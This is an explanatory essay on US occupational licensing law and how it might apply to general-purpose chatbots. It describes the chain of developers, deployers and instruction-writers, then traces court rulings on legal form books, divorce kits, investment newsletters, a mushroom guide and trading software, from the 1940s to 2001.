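# Occupational licensing law, general-purpose AI and the people who write its instructions

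## What a professional licence controls, and who shapes an AI answer

An occupational licence is a government permission that a person must have to do a defined kind of work. In the United States, the states issue most of them, to lawyers, doctors, nurses, counsellors, barbers and many others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6% of employed Americans hold one, including 59.8% of those in legal occupations and 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technicians. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and more than 20% today.

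Legislators wrote occupational licensing laws for people who advise or treat clients one at a time. Chatbots now answer legal and medical questions for anyone who asks, and states and private plaintiffs have begun to invoke these laws against the companies that run the chatbots. The disputes depend on the meaning of old statutory words such as "practice", "advice" and "person". They also depend on how a chatbot produces an answer, because several people who never meet the user can influence what it says.

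### Licences, certification and registration

Licensing is the strictest of three common ways to regulate an occupation. Certification reserves a title: anyone may do the work, but only people who have met a set standard may call themselves certified. Registration obliges workers to put their name, address and services on a government list before they start, with no proof of training. States use it for some building contractors and seldom for health workers. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) compares the three in this way:

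| | Does a worker need it to do the work? | Does it reserve a title? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | No | Yes |
| Registration | Yes | No |

A credential's name does not reliably show whether it is a licence or a certification. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a federally regulated nursing home, so the certificate is in effect a licence. Many doctors hold a state licence and also a "board certification" from a private body, which employers value but the state does not require.

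A licensing law usually contains two separate rules. A practice restriction bars unlicensed people from doing the work, whatever they call themselves. A title restriction bars them from using a professional title or implying that they hold a licence. New York's medical practice act, in the New York State Education Department's *Article 131*, combines both in one sentence, under which only licensed or otherwise authorized people may practise medicine or use the title "physician". An unlicensed healer can therefore break the practice restriction even after telling every patient "I am not a doctor", and an unlicensed person who treats nobody can break the title restriction by printing "physician" on a business card.

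According to the New York State Education Department's *Article 130 General Provisions Subarticle 1, Introductory Summary*, a licence gives its holder the right to practise and to use the title, and also makes them subject to discipline for professional misconduct. Patients of an unlicensed healer have no such disciplinary process to turn to.

### How broadly the statutes define practice

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Attorneys-at-Law* defines the practice of law as "performing any legal service for any other person, firm or corporation", whether paid or unpaid. It lists particular acts, including drafting deeds and wills, giving an opinion on someone's legal rights, and "assisting by advice, counsel, or otherwise in any legal work", but the list does not narrow the general definition. A separate section forbids unlicensed people from presenting themselves "as competent or qualified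 to give legal advice".

New York's definition of medicine is about as wide: "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for anything from a disease or an injury to a simple pain. Read literally, it covers a parent who gives a child something for a headache. Prosecutors do not bring such cases, but the text alone does little to show where practice begins. The practice of law has no national definition either. The American Bar Association, the main national organization of lawyers, leaves the definition to each state, and Shipman (2019) found no strong consensus on it in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom*.

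### Who enforces the rules, and against whom

Unauthorized practice, which means doing work reserved to a licensed profession without the licence, is a felony in New York. The New York State Education Department's *Article 130 General Provisions Subarticle 4, Unauthorized Acts* applies the offence to anyone who practises without authority, offers to practise or claims to be able to, and to anyone who aids or abets an unlicensed person to practise. Using a reserved title without authority is a misdemeanor. The education department investigates and refers the violations it can substantiate to the state attorney general for prosecution, where proof of one prohibited act is enough.

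The department can also act without a criminal trial. It can order a person to stop, and the person has thirty days to ask for a hearing. In egregious cases it can seek repayment of customers and civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation. At the hearing it only has to show that the violation more likely than not took place.

North Carolina gives lawyers and injured customers a larger part in enforcement. A district attorney must sue to stop unauthorized practice if any state bar member or bar association applies for it, and must also indict when informed of a violation. The offence is a misdemeanor, and the offender may not collect a fee for the work. Anyone damaged by a person who knowingly violates the law, or who knowingly aids and abets someone else's unauthorized practice, can sue for compensation and attorneys' fees.

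Licensing laws are full of the word "person" because their drafters had human practitioners in mind. An applicant for a medical licence in New York must have a medical degree and approved experience, pass an examination, ordinarily be at least twenty-one, and be "of good moral character". The licence lasts for life unless regulators take it away. Neither software nor a company can meet these conditions, so states dealt with companies separately. North Carolina forbids corporations to practise law or give legal advice, with an exception for lawyers' own professional corporations. Illinois has one statute from the mid-1800s for unlicensed individuals and another from 1917 for corporations (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Since companies run the large chatbots, which of two such statutes applies can matter a good deal.

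### The usual exemptions

People may represent themselves. North Carolina's ban on appearing in court without a licence does not apply to a party acting "in his own behalf". The exemption covers only the litigant, and Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who gives the legal advice is not exempt.

Other exemptions cover emergencies and routine paperwork. In North Carolina anyone may draw up a will for a person so close to death that there is no time to find a lawyer. Estate agents may fill in preprinted forms and car dealers may complete sale documents. New York exempts emergency medical help, religious practice, supervised medical students and out-of-state doctors who consult with a local one. The "scrivener's exception" in law lets an unlicensed person write down what someone else dictates, as long as the writer adds no advice or legal judgment.

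The exemption with most bearing on chatbots is the one for publishing general information. Some states have put it in their statutes. In Texas, according to TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*, publishing or selling books, forms or computer software is not the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. North Carolina has a narrower exemption for websites that generate a legal document from a customer's answers, and one of its conditions is that a licensed lawyer has reviewed every template. Elsewhere the exemption comes from court rulings. Judges have distinguished information offered to anyone from individualized advice, meaning advice fitted to the facts of one known person. Markovich and Friedman, in *When technology & regulation clash*, summarize the result: general legal information does not become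 individualized advice merely because the publisher gives it a structured and practical form. (Markovich heads the Justice Technology Association, a trade body.)

### Why states license, and the complaint against it

The official reason for licensing is to protect the public, because patients and clients often cannot judge an adviser's skill until it is too late. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, saying the rule protected the litigant "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". But New Hampshire passed a law in 1842 that let any citizen over twenty-one practise law, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave every voter the same right. The US Supreme Court confirmed in Dent v. West Virginia (1889) that a state may require physicians to hold a licence. Shipman gives a further reason for licensing lawyers, which is that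 clients who hire one gain enforceable rights to care, loyalty and confidentiality that they would not have if they took advice from somebody else.

Critics usually complain that licensing protects the people who already hold licences. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, accepts that some licences make sense but cites the supply of American doctors as a case where regulation has also restricted entry. Between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50% while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. Applicants have outnumbered places by more than two to one every year since 2003. The FTC, the federal competition agency, has likewise argued that workers could do many licensed jobs safely with lighter requirements or none.

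Carollo and colleagues found evidence for both accounts. States licensed occupations earlier and more widely where a practitioner's error could harm consumers more seriously, as the public-protection account predicts. But across nine large occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years. States also eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licensing, and they seldom repealed a licensing requirement.

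Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, found that licensed workers in their 44-country study earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. This gap does not settle the argument, because it could come from keeping competitors out or from better service that customers pay more for.

### The chain behind an AI answer

The first company to shape a chatbot's answer is the developer, which trains the model. A general-purpose model is not trained for any single task, so the same system can discuss a lease, a rash or a pension. Training determines what the model can do and how it responds when nobody has given it special instructions. In a court filing that Kalish quotes, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said the system works by "predicting the most appropriate sequence of words based on its training".

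The deployer is the company or person who offers an AI system to users. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. A housing charity that pays to run another company's model on its own website is only a deployer. Deployers usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before any user's message. The charity might instruct the model to discuss only housing, ask which state the tenant lives in, and give the number of a legal aid office.

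Other people can also add instructions. Some platforms let members create a custom character by writing a name, a description and directions for its behaviour. The platform feeds that text to the model whenever anyone opens the character. Other writers share instruction files, plain documents with directions for a model to follow when carrying out a task. A user copies such a file into whatever chatbot they already have, and the file's writer need not run a service or know who the users are.

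The user's question comes last, with whatever facts the user chooses to give. The software combines the layers into one input, from which the model generates its answer a few letters or a word at a time. A change at any layer can change the answer. But the people who write a system prompt, a character or an instruction file do so before the user asks the question, and they do not write the sentences the user reads. Here, an instruction-writer is anyone who writes text that directs how an AI system will answer other people.

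### Five ways to help one tenant

Suppose a landlord has sued a tenant for eviction over unpaid rent. The tenant has to fill in a court form by a deadline, and may lose without a hearing if they miss it. The landlord gave fewer days' notice than state law requires, and the form has a box for that defence, but the tenant doesn't know about it. The tenant has no lawyer, which is common. Markovich and Friedman put the share of state court cases with at least one self-represented party at three-quarters. Five kinds of help are available to the tenant. Whether any of them is unauthorized practice of law depends on distinctions that courts first drew for books and forms.

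(a) **A printed guide.** A publisher sells a booklet on eviction that explains the notice rule and includes the form and a completed sample. The author knows nothing about this tenant, who has to count the days and decide whether the rule applies.

(b) With **question-and-answer form software**, a website asks a fixed set of questions, including the date of the notice, and fills in the form. Its programmers decided beforehand which answers lead to which box. Shipman describes the version sold by LegalZoom, an online legal-documents company. A customer's earlier answers determine the later questions, employees check the responses for spelling and completeness, and the software then produces a document suited to the customer's state.

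(c) **A general chatbot with no special instructions.** The tenant types in the story and asks what to do. Nobody has given the chatbot instructions about eviction. It may ask when the notice arrived, spot the defence and draft the answer, or it may miss the defence altogether. The result may be different if the tenant tries again.

(d) **A freely posted instruction file.** A volunteer who knows the local housing court writes instructions for any chatbot to take a tenant through the form. The chatbot is to ask for the state and the date of the notice, check the number of days against the statute, explain each box, and draft the wording. The tenant downloads the file and loads it into a chatbot of their choice. The volunteer charges nothing and never sees the conversation.

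(e) **A hosted assistant called "Tenant Lawyer".** A named person builds an assistant and puts it on a website for tenants to use directly. Its instructions could match the volunteer's file word for word, but the builder chooses the model, keeps control of the instructions, and can change or close the service. The tenant types the facts of the case into a product that has "Lawyer" in its name, on a page that names the builder.

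## Books, forms and newsletters, 1930s to 1985

### The campaign against lay competitors

In 1933 the American Bar Association appointed a Committee on Unauthorized Practice, and in the following years local bar associations took lay competitors to court. Recent statutes made this easier. Michigan's 1915 law was only a title restriction. The legislature added a practice restriction in 1919 and made violations punishable as contempt of court in 1931, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *State Bar v. Cramer* (1976).

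New York's statute of 1937 allowed any bar association incorporated in the state to start a contempt case, so lawyers did not have to persuade a prosecutor to act. The New York County Lawyers' Association, in Manhattan, used this power repeatedly. Its Committee on Unlawful Practice of the Law was active by June 1939, the date of a committee letter that appears with the association's *Ethics Opinion 354* (1940). The trial judge Schreiber (1943) heard the association's complaint against a tax-management company and the financial publisher Standard and Poor's in *In re New York Cnty. Lawyers' Ass'n*.

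The Michigan legislature never defined the practice of law and left judges to decide case by case what an unlicensed person could do. The same Manhattan association brought the case that first separated publishing from the practice of law.

### A best-selling book of forms

Norman Dacey, a Connecticut estate planner without a law licence, promoted living trusts. An owner puts property into a living trust while alive so that it can pass to heirs without probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. Dacey gave prospective customers a 30-page booklet, met them, supervised them as they filled in forms, and prepared trusts and wills to suit their needs. He earned a 6% commission on the mutual-fund shares he sold them. The Connecticut courts ordered him to stop drafting these documents and advising on them.

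He then put the forms into a book, *How to Avoid Probate!*, with about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms. The forms included 26 trust documents and 12 wills, on perforated pages, each with instructions for filling in the blanks and signing. Dacey assured readers that the forms were "legally correct", and the cover described him as "America's best-known professional estate planner". The book sold more than 600,000 copies.

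In September 1967 a New York trial judge found Dacey guilty of criminal contempt for practising law without a licence and fined him $250, with 30 days in jail if he failed to pay. The judge held that the publisher and two booksellers had also practised law illegally. The order barred all of them from telling New Yorkers, in any medium, that any form was suitable for a particular legal purpose. In October an appeals court upheld the judgment against Dacey by four votes to one. It narrowed the order against the publisher and booksellers to Dacey's book and similar versions of it.

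Eager (1967), in *New York Cnty. Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, wrote for the four-justice majority. He reasoned that choosing the right form and telling someone how to fill it in is lawyers' work, and that only the copying is clerical. Eager thought it did not matter that Dacey never met his readers, because Dacey presented himself as an expert and intended laypeople to act on his instructions. He cited a Massachusetts ruling that broadcasting legal advice on the radio was unlawful practice. He thought it senseless to let someone sell advice "on a wholesale basis" when he could not sell it to one client. He added that courts could discipline a lawyer who gave bad advice but could control Dacey only by stopping him.

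Stevens was the only dissenter in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*. He pointed out that nobody regarded publishing a legal text or blank forms as practising law, and that many respected texts already combined the two with directions for completing the forms. Legal practice, he wrote, essentially meant "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation", and Dacey had no client. A law professor's lectures were not practice, because the students had no transaction immediately in hand. Dacey's readers chose their own forms and did not rely on him to pick one that suited them. Stevens added that in every earlier case in which a court found unlawful practice, somebody had employed the defendant, expressly or implicitly.

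This reasoning also explains why Dacey lost in Connecticut but won in New York with much the same forms. In Connecticut he had tailored documents to individual customers.

Stevens found no evidence that the book had misled anyone in more than a year on sale. He wrote that people have a right to represent themselves and take the risk, and that the state could prosecute false advertising under other laws. He also objected that the order would make publishers and booksellers responsible for judging the contents of everything they sold. Later in 1967, New York's highest court reversed the judgment in *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey* and adopted his dissent as its reasoning.

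Eager's wholesale argument has some force. A mistake in one of Dacey's will forms could affect many more families than a mistake by one unlicensed adviser, and it might be discovered only after the signer had died. Stevens's answer depended on who applies the advice, because a reader has to decide which form fits and cannot suppose that Dacey has considered their case. He did not claim that general advice was safer.

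### Divorce kits and typing services

The decision bound only New York. Florida's Supreme Court rejected it in 1974 and allowed the sale of legal forms only if they came without instructions. Meanwhile, states were making divorce simpler. Michigan's no-fault law took effect in January 1972 and left a single ground for divorce, which the complaint had to state in the statute's own words. Small businesses offered to help couples who agreed on the terms and did not want to pay a lawyer.

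The Oregon Divorce Council sold a kit for $40, with forms and a manual that followed an imaginary couple, Mary and John Doe, through their case. For another $15, its staff would complete the forms from a questionnaire or an interview. It had 1,300 to 1,500 customers in a little over two years, and about half paid for this service. The trial judge banned the whole business. In *Oregon State Bar v. Gilchrist*, McAllister (1975), writing for the state's supreme court, followed the Dacey dissent and lifted the ban on selling and advertising the kits, but kept the ban on personal help with choosing, completing or using the forms. The court also left in place a clause that forbade the sellers to question customers "by form or otherwise" in order to fill in the papers, which covered written questionnaires as well as interviews.

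In Detroit, Virginia Cramer's firm charged $75 or $100 plus costs and offered no take-home kit. Staff interviewed each customer, prepared each document when the case reached that stage, and supplied suggested testimony for the hearing. Cramer kept working after a judge ordered her to stop in 1973, and spent a night in jail. The majority in *State Bar v. Cramer* held that she could sell forms with general instructions, but that personal advice about ending a specific marriage was unauthorized practice.

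Marilyn Brumbaugh advertised "Marilyn's Secretarial Service" in Florida newspapers and charged $50 to prepare the papers for an uncontested divorce. She kept four sets of documents, asked customers about custody, child support and alimony, and picked the set that fitted. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court dropped its objection to printed instructions and let her sell forms with explanations. It also let her type the forms if she only copied what customers had written down.

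| Act | Oregon, 1975 | Michigan, 1976 | Florida, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling and advertising forms with general written instructions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Typing a customer's own written answers into the forms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if the typist only copies |
| Choosing the form for a customer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Correcting a customer's errors and omissions | Forbidden, as help with completing forms | Forbidden, as help with completing forms | Forbidden by name |
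| Advising a customer on testimony or evidence | Forbidden, as advice on using the forms | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Applied to eviction, these rulings would let a publisher print "if the landlord gave less than ten days' notice, tick box 4", but not give the same instruction to a tenant who telephoned with the dates. Florida's judges justified the difference by assuming that people use a pamphlet for what it is worth but tend to rely on an individual who seems to have expertise. The ban on corrections went further than this reason requires. A typist who noticed that a customer had left out a child's date of birth could not point it out, although doing so takes no legal judgment.

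The bar associations had little evidence of harm. No customer had complained about Brumbaugh. The Oregon State Bar called four of the Council's customers as witnesses, and all four had obtained their divorces, although two had hired a lawyer. One form awarded the husband a house that the couple only rented, and the judge corrected it at the hearing. But a Portland court clerk testified that in eight or nine of every ten do-it-yourself cases he had to fill in part of the papers or finish some other task. Many kit buyers seem to have needed the kind of help that the sellers could no longer give.

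Kavanagh dissented in *State Bar v. Cramer* for this reason and predicted that Cramer's customers would go to court less prepared. His colleague Levin argued that standard papers for a couple with no dispute over children, property or alimony require no professional judgment, and that unlicensed staff prepared them in many law offices. Cramer told customers with an unresolved dispute to see a lawyer, and by one estimate had referred more than 600 cases. Levin suggested that the legislature license lay advocates, which would preserve the service and give the state a way to deal with abuses.

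The Florida Supreme Court's *The Florida Bar v. Furman* (1979) concerned another woman who prepared divorce papers. She argued that the rules in Brumbaugh's case violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and a free press. The bar did not allege that she had harmed any customer, but the court ruled against her. More than thirty years earlier, in a case about trade unions, the US Supreme Court had considered how far a state may license people who speak for a living.

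### Licensing a calling and licensing a speech

A 1943 Texas law required paid union organizers to get a card from the state before asking anyone to join. R. J. Thomas, president of the national autoworkers' union, came to Texas that September to address oil workers near Houston. About six hours before the meeting, he received a court order not to solicit members without a card. He spoke anyway, to about 300 people, and invited them all to join the oil workers' union, then asked one man, Pat O'Sullivan, by name. A judge sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine.

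In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the sentence on free-speech grounds. The Texas judge had imposed a single penalty for both invitations, so the majority did not decide whether the state could have punished the personal invitation alone.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, distinguishing between practising a vocation and making a public speech. A state may require a licence to practise law for a living, he wrote, but it may not stop an unlicensed person from giving a public talk on workers' rights. It may license doctors, but it could not make it a crime to urge people "to follow or reject any school of medical thought". Jackson reasoned that a government may protect the public from untrustworthy or incompetent people who practise an occupation for money, but not from false doctrine, because the First Amendment leaves each person to judge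 what is true.

Jackson admitted that one category shades into the other. He also warned that governments seldom ban speech openly and tend instead to associate it with something they may regulate, such as "solicitation". When the two can be separated, he thought, the state should stop the harmful conduct and permit the speech. Justice Owen Roberts, in dissent, thought Texas had regulated solicitation itself. He wrote that the law applied to a transaction, and that doctors, lawyers and insurance agents all had to identify themselves to the state in the same way.

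Jackson's examples are a law practice and a speech at a public meeting. They are little help in deciding how to treat someone who regularly sells subscribers specific printed advice.

### The adviser who lost his registration

Christopher Lowe's company was a registered investment adviser from 1974 to 1981. During those years courts convicted him of misappropriating a client's money, advising without registering in New York, tampering with evidence and stealing from a bank. The tampering concerned a client who was trying to recover $10,000. According to the Justice Department's brief, Lowe offered the court a copy of a $10 money order, altered to read $10,000, as proof of payment.

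In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, revoked the company's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, recommended particular stocks to buy, sell or hold, and advertised a telephone hotline. The SEC asked a federal court to stop him. The trial judge let the newsletters continue but barred Lowe from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court then barred him from selling advice about specific securities in print as well, and compared him to a disbarred lawyer selling legal advice.

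In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Lowe, but they split five to three over the reason. The five relied on the wording of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for pay, advises others about securities "either directly or through publications or writings". Lowe fitted this definition, but the majority held that he also fitted the Act's exclusion for the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

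The majority read "bona fide" to mean genuine and to describe the publication, so Lowe's criminal record was irrelevant. His newsletters contained disinterested commentary and did not promote stocks in which he had an interest. The majority considered them "regular" because he had not timed them to market events, although he had published only eight issues of a supposedly twice-monthly letter in 15 months. The majority also relied on the Act's history. The advisers who testified to Congress in 1940 described a confidential relationship with each client, and one called the business "tailor-made". The majority concluded that Congress meant to regulate personalized advice and to avoid licensing the press. As long as Lowe's communications with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal", the exclusion presumably covered him.

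Justice Byron White, writing for the other three, thought this reading gave the words "through publications or writings" almost no effect. He noted that of the about 750 advisers who registered in the Act's first year, 165 sold only uniform publications. The majority's reading would also exempt newsletters from the Act's antifraud rules, including those the SEC used against publishers who bought a stock, recommended it and sold when the price rose. White therefore counted Lowe as an adviser under the Act and had to decide whether the Constitution allowed the ban.

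White began with the accepted rule that a state may license professions whose work consists of talking. The words two people use to make a contract are incidental to a transaction that the state may regulate, and a professional's words to a client are likewise incidental to the practice of the profession. White described the practitioner as someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and claims to exercise judgment for that client in light of the client's own needs and circumstances. In his view, a general licensing law for such people did not raise a First Amendment question.

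Where there is no "personal nexus between professional and client", and a speaker does not claim to exercise judgment for a particular individual "with whose circumstances he is directly acquainted", a licensing requirement becomes a regulation of speaking or publishing, and the First Amendment applies in full. The ban on Lowe failed even under the weaker protection that courts give to commercial speech, because it suppressed honest advice along with fraudulent advice on the mere chance that he would commit fraud in future.

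White would still have let the SEC apply its fraud and reporting rules to newsletter publishers and punish unregistered people who sold personal advice to individual clients. Only three justices supported his opinion, so the personal nexus test did not bind other courts.

### Where the test gives no easy answer

Lowe did not contest the ban on a telephone line for subscribers who wanted personalized advice, but the trial judge's order covered any information he gave subscribers by telephone. Under White's test the medium should not matter. A recorded message that every caller hears is a publication, but Lowe is practicing a profession if he discusses one caller's shares with her. But the same line can carry both. A subscriber who calls for the latest recommendation may mention that she is about to retire, and if Lowe then adjusts his answer, he has begun to exercise judgment for her.

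The majority said that bulletins sent out "from time to time" in response to market events would not count as regular publications, so their publisher would have to register even if every reader received the same text. But White's constitutional test would protect the publisher, because the advice does not depend on any reader's circumstances. The same issue arose again when companies began to sell trading software, which can produce a signal at any moment.

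An adviser might also send the same newsletter to several existing clients. The SEC argued that this was a recognized way of practising as an adviser. The majority declined to decide the point, because Lowe's newsletters were not sent that way. White's test does not clearly settle it either, since the adviser has a personal relationship with each client but uses nothing he has learned from it.

A newspaper column that answers readers' letters may be the hardest of these cases. Suppose a reader writes that her brother is contesting their mother's will and gives the dates, and the columnist prints an answer. Read literally, Stevens's phrase about a particular person in a particular situation covers this. But he also wrote of advice to a "designated or readily identified person", and initials at the foot of a letter may identify nobody. The columnist knows only as much about the reader's circumstances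 as fits in a few paragraphs, asks no further questions, handles none of her papers and writes for thousands of other readers. It is hard to call that taking her affairs in hand, as White's test requires, so the column is probably publishing, while the same answer in a private letter would probably be practice. But White also noted, without objection, that SEC staff treated regular investment columnists as advisers even when their newspapers were exempt. A dispute over a printed answer to a reader's letter reached a federal court in 2013, when the parenting columnist John Rosemond sued Kentucky officials.

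## Instructions that a machine carries out, 1991 to 2001

The rulings for Norman Dacey and Christopher Lowe assumed a reader who weighs a text and then decides what to do. But a pilot in cloud steers by a chart, a trader may buy whenever a screen shows "buy", and a computer executes a program without evaluating it. Between 1991 and 2001, federal judges had to decide whether such texts deserve the same protection as a book of forms or a newsletter.

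### The mushroom guide

Two mushroom enthusiasts bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, by two British authors, to help them find wild mushrooms to eat. In 1988 they ate mushrooms they had picked using its descriptions, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, alleging that the book was wrong about how to identify the deadliest species. Putnam had not written or edited the book, but had bought finished copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States.

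One of their claims rested on product liability, the rule that a seller must pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller took every possible care. The claim could succeed only if the contents of a book count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), Judge Joseph Sneed of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that they do not. A volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, he wrote, consists of paper and print, which may be a product, and of ideas and expression, which are not. The standard statement of the rule listed only physical things, such as tyres, cars and insecticides. Sneed also feared that people would stop writing about subjects like felling trees or keeping bees if they had to pay for every innocent error that hurt a reader.

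The injured readers proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that teach a dangerous physical activity. Sneed doubted that judges could draw that line. He did not want the rule to cover a book on how to exercise but not a book on how to live a good life.

The readers had a better argument from aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. One of those courts, in California, dealt with a chart that omitted the highest land near a landing site. A chart and a mushroom guide both describe natural features, and people use both while doing something dangerous. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product too, even though a book's contents are not. This was only a passing remark, because the case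 did not involve software.

The comparison is open to doubt, because someone who checks a mushroom against a printed description does much the same thing as a pilot who checks a valley against a chart, and the pilot has to use judgment too. Sneed relied on the difference between mechanical data and "pure thought and expression", but many practical texts contain both.

The readers also lost their claim that Putnam had been careless. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. Putnam also did not have to print a warning that the guide was incomplete, since it would have had to check the facts to know what to warn about. A publisher can take on a duty to check something by vouching for it, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine had done by giving a product its seal. The court did not decide what the authors owed their readers, because the readers had sued only the publisher.

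### Trading software that the user interprets

*Winter* concerned payment after an injury. In the commodity cases, the government wanted authors to register before they sold anything.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or Swiss francs, at a set price on a later date. Traders can lose more than they put in. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets for the federal government, administers a law that requires "commodity trading advisors" to register. The definition covers people who advise on futures for profit, including through publications and electronic media. Like the securities law in Lowe's case, it excludes publishers, but only those whose advice is "solely incidental" to their business, so someone who made a living selling futures advice could not use the exclusion. Judges therefore had to face the constitutional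 question that the majority in Lowe's case had avoided.

Frank Taucher, Robert Miner and Stephen Briese sold futures newsletters, books, trading manuals or software. They asked a federal court to rule that they could publish without registering with the CFTC. Registration cost $100 a year and required some ethics training. The CFTC could inspect a registrant's records and could refuse an applicant for "moral turpitude" or lack of financial responsibility. Publishing without registering was a felony that carried up to five years in prison.

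Judge Urbina of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard evidence for three days in May 1999. The court's decision, *Taucher v. Born* (1999), describes how Miner's software worked. The user supplied a series of prices, real or hypothetical, and chose numerical settings for the analysis. The program calculated an output, which the user had to interpret. It collected no information about the user's savings, aims or appetite for risk, so any two people who entered the same prices and settings got the same result. Briese's program went further and produced signals to buy or sell currencies. He had stopped selling it because he feared prosecution.

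Urbina applied Justice White's personal nexus test from Lowe's case, although only three justices had endorsed it. The three publishers gave every customer the same advice, never advised anyone individually, and never traded for anyone. He concluded that they sold ideas and did not practise a profession. He also relied on Justice Jackson's view that the government may not protect the public from false doctrine. For these publishers, registration was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. Judges presume such rules unconstitutional, and Urbina did not think the mere chance of future fraud could justify this one.

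He found that most registered trading advisors ran one trading program for all their clients, gave them little advice, and traded their money without asking them to approve each trade. In this field, then, practitioners differed from publishers more in controlling clients' accounts than in giving individualized advice.

The CFTC soon backed down, and on 3 March 2000 it published a rule exempting newsletter publishers, software developers and website operators, according to *First Amendment Lawsuit Ends CFTC's Campaign Against On-Line Publishers and Software Developers* (2000), a press release from the Institute for Justice, which represented the publishers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed briefs supporting the publishers, said the exemption was for standardized advice. The rule appeared about five weeks before the appeal was due to be argued.

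### Trading signals that the user obeys

Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, began with a printed manual on day trading, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Commodity Futures Trading v. AVCO Financial Corp* (1998). In 1989 it released a trading system called Recurrence. The first two versions were books and the next three were software. When a customer connected the software to a live feed of futures prices, the software displayed instructions to buy or sell. Recurrence sold for $1,500 to $4,500, and sales came to more than $4 million.

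One advertisement claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704. AVCO did not disclose in its advertisements that such figures came from simulated trades, and people who traded on the signals lost heavily. The CFTC sued for fraud and failure to register.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the findings against Vartuli on both grounds. On fraud, the easier ground, Judge Sack held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, and that the CFTC could punish them whether or not AVCO had to register.

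On registration, he relied first on the statute. AVCO's whole business was telling people, for profit, when to trade, so it was a trading advisor and the publishers' exclusion did not apply. He added a reason from a similar case in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and two other states. A program that signals only when the market meets certain conditions does not supply information "regularly", as the exclusion required.

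Sack then turned to the First Amendment, and several of his points favoured Vartuli. He wrote that the electronic form of the signals did not matter, because *Leaves of Grass* has the same protection on a screen as on paper. The signals were also not commercial speech, the less protected category that covers advertising, because they did more than propose a sale. Sack doubted the trial judge's finding that the advice was personal, since AVCO had not tailored it to individual customers' needs and resources. If the signals were protected speech, a registration requirement would be a prior restraint.

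But Sack concluded that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not protected speech. AVCO had promised an automatic system with "NOTHING to interpret" and told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing". It expected them to sell when the program displayed "sell". Sack reasoned that words used in this way work like a command that starts or stops a machine, because they produce an action without "the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the search for truth, personal autonomy and democratic government, therefore did not apply. AVCO could have programmed the software to place the trades itself, and Sack thought it irrelevant that a person passed on the order instead.

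Sack set three limits on this holding. First, some customers had probably treated the signals as information to consider, and for them the signals might well have been protected speech. AVCO still had to register because it also sold the program as an automatic system. Second, he sent the trial judge's order back to be narrowed to automatic trading systems, because as written it would have barred Vartuli from selling the same program as market commentary without registering. Third, he noted that officers give orders to soldiers, diners to waiters and doctors to patients, and he warned judges to examine each kind of instruction carefully before denying it protection. One of the three judges agreed only with the result on registration, because he thought the court should not reach constitutional questions unnecessarily.

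| | Software in *Taucher* | Recurrence in *Vartuli* |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplied | Price data and, for Miner's program, chosen settings | A live feed of market prices |
| What the user was meant to do | Interpret the output and decide whether to trade | Carry out each signal |
| Seller's contact with users | No individual advice about the output | Occasional telephone advice, and a list of brokers willing to trade on the signals |
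| Could the government require registration? | No | Yes, for the system as sold |

Neither seller tailored its software to a customer's circumstances. Urbina had distinguished an earlier ruling against AVCO by pointing to its telephone advice and its brokers, which suggested a relationship with each customer. Sack relied mainly on customers' obedience to the software's instructions, so under his reasoning AVCO would have had to register even if it had never spoken to a customer.

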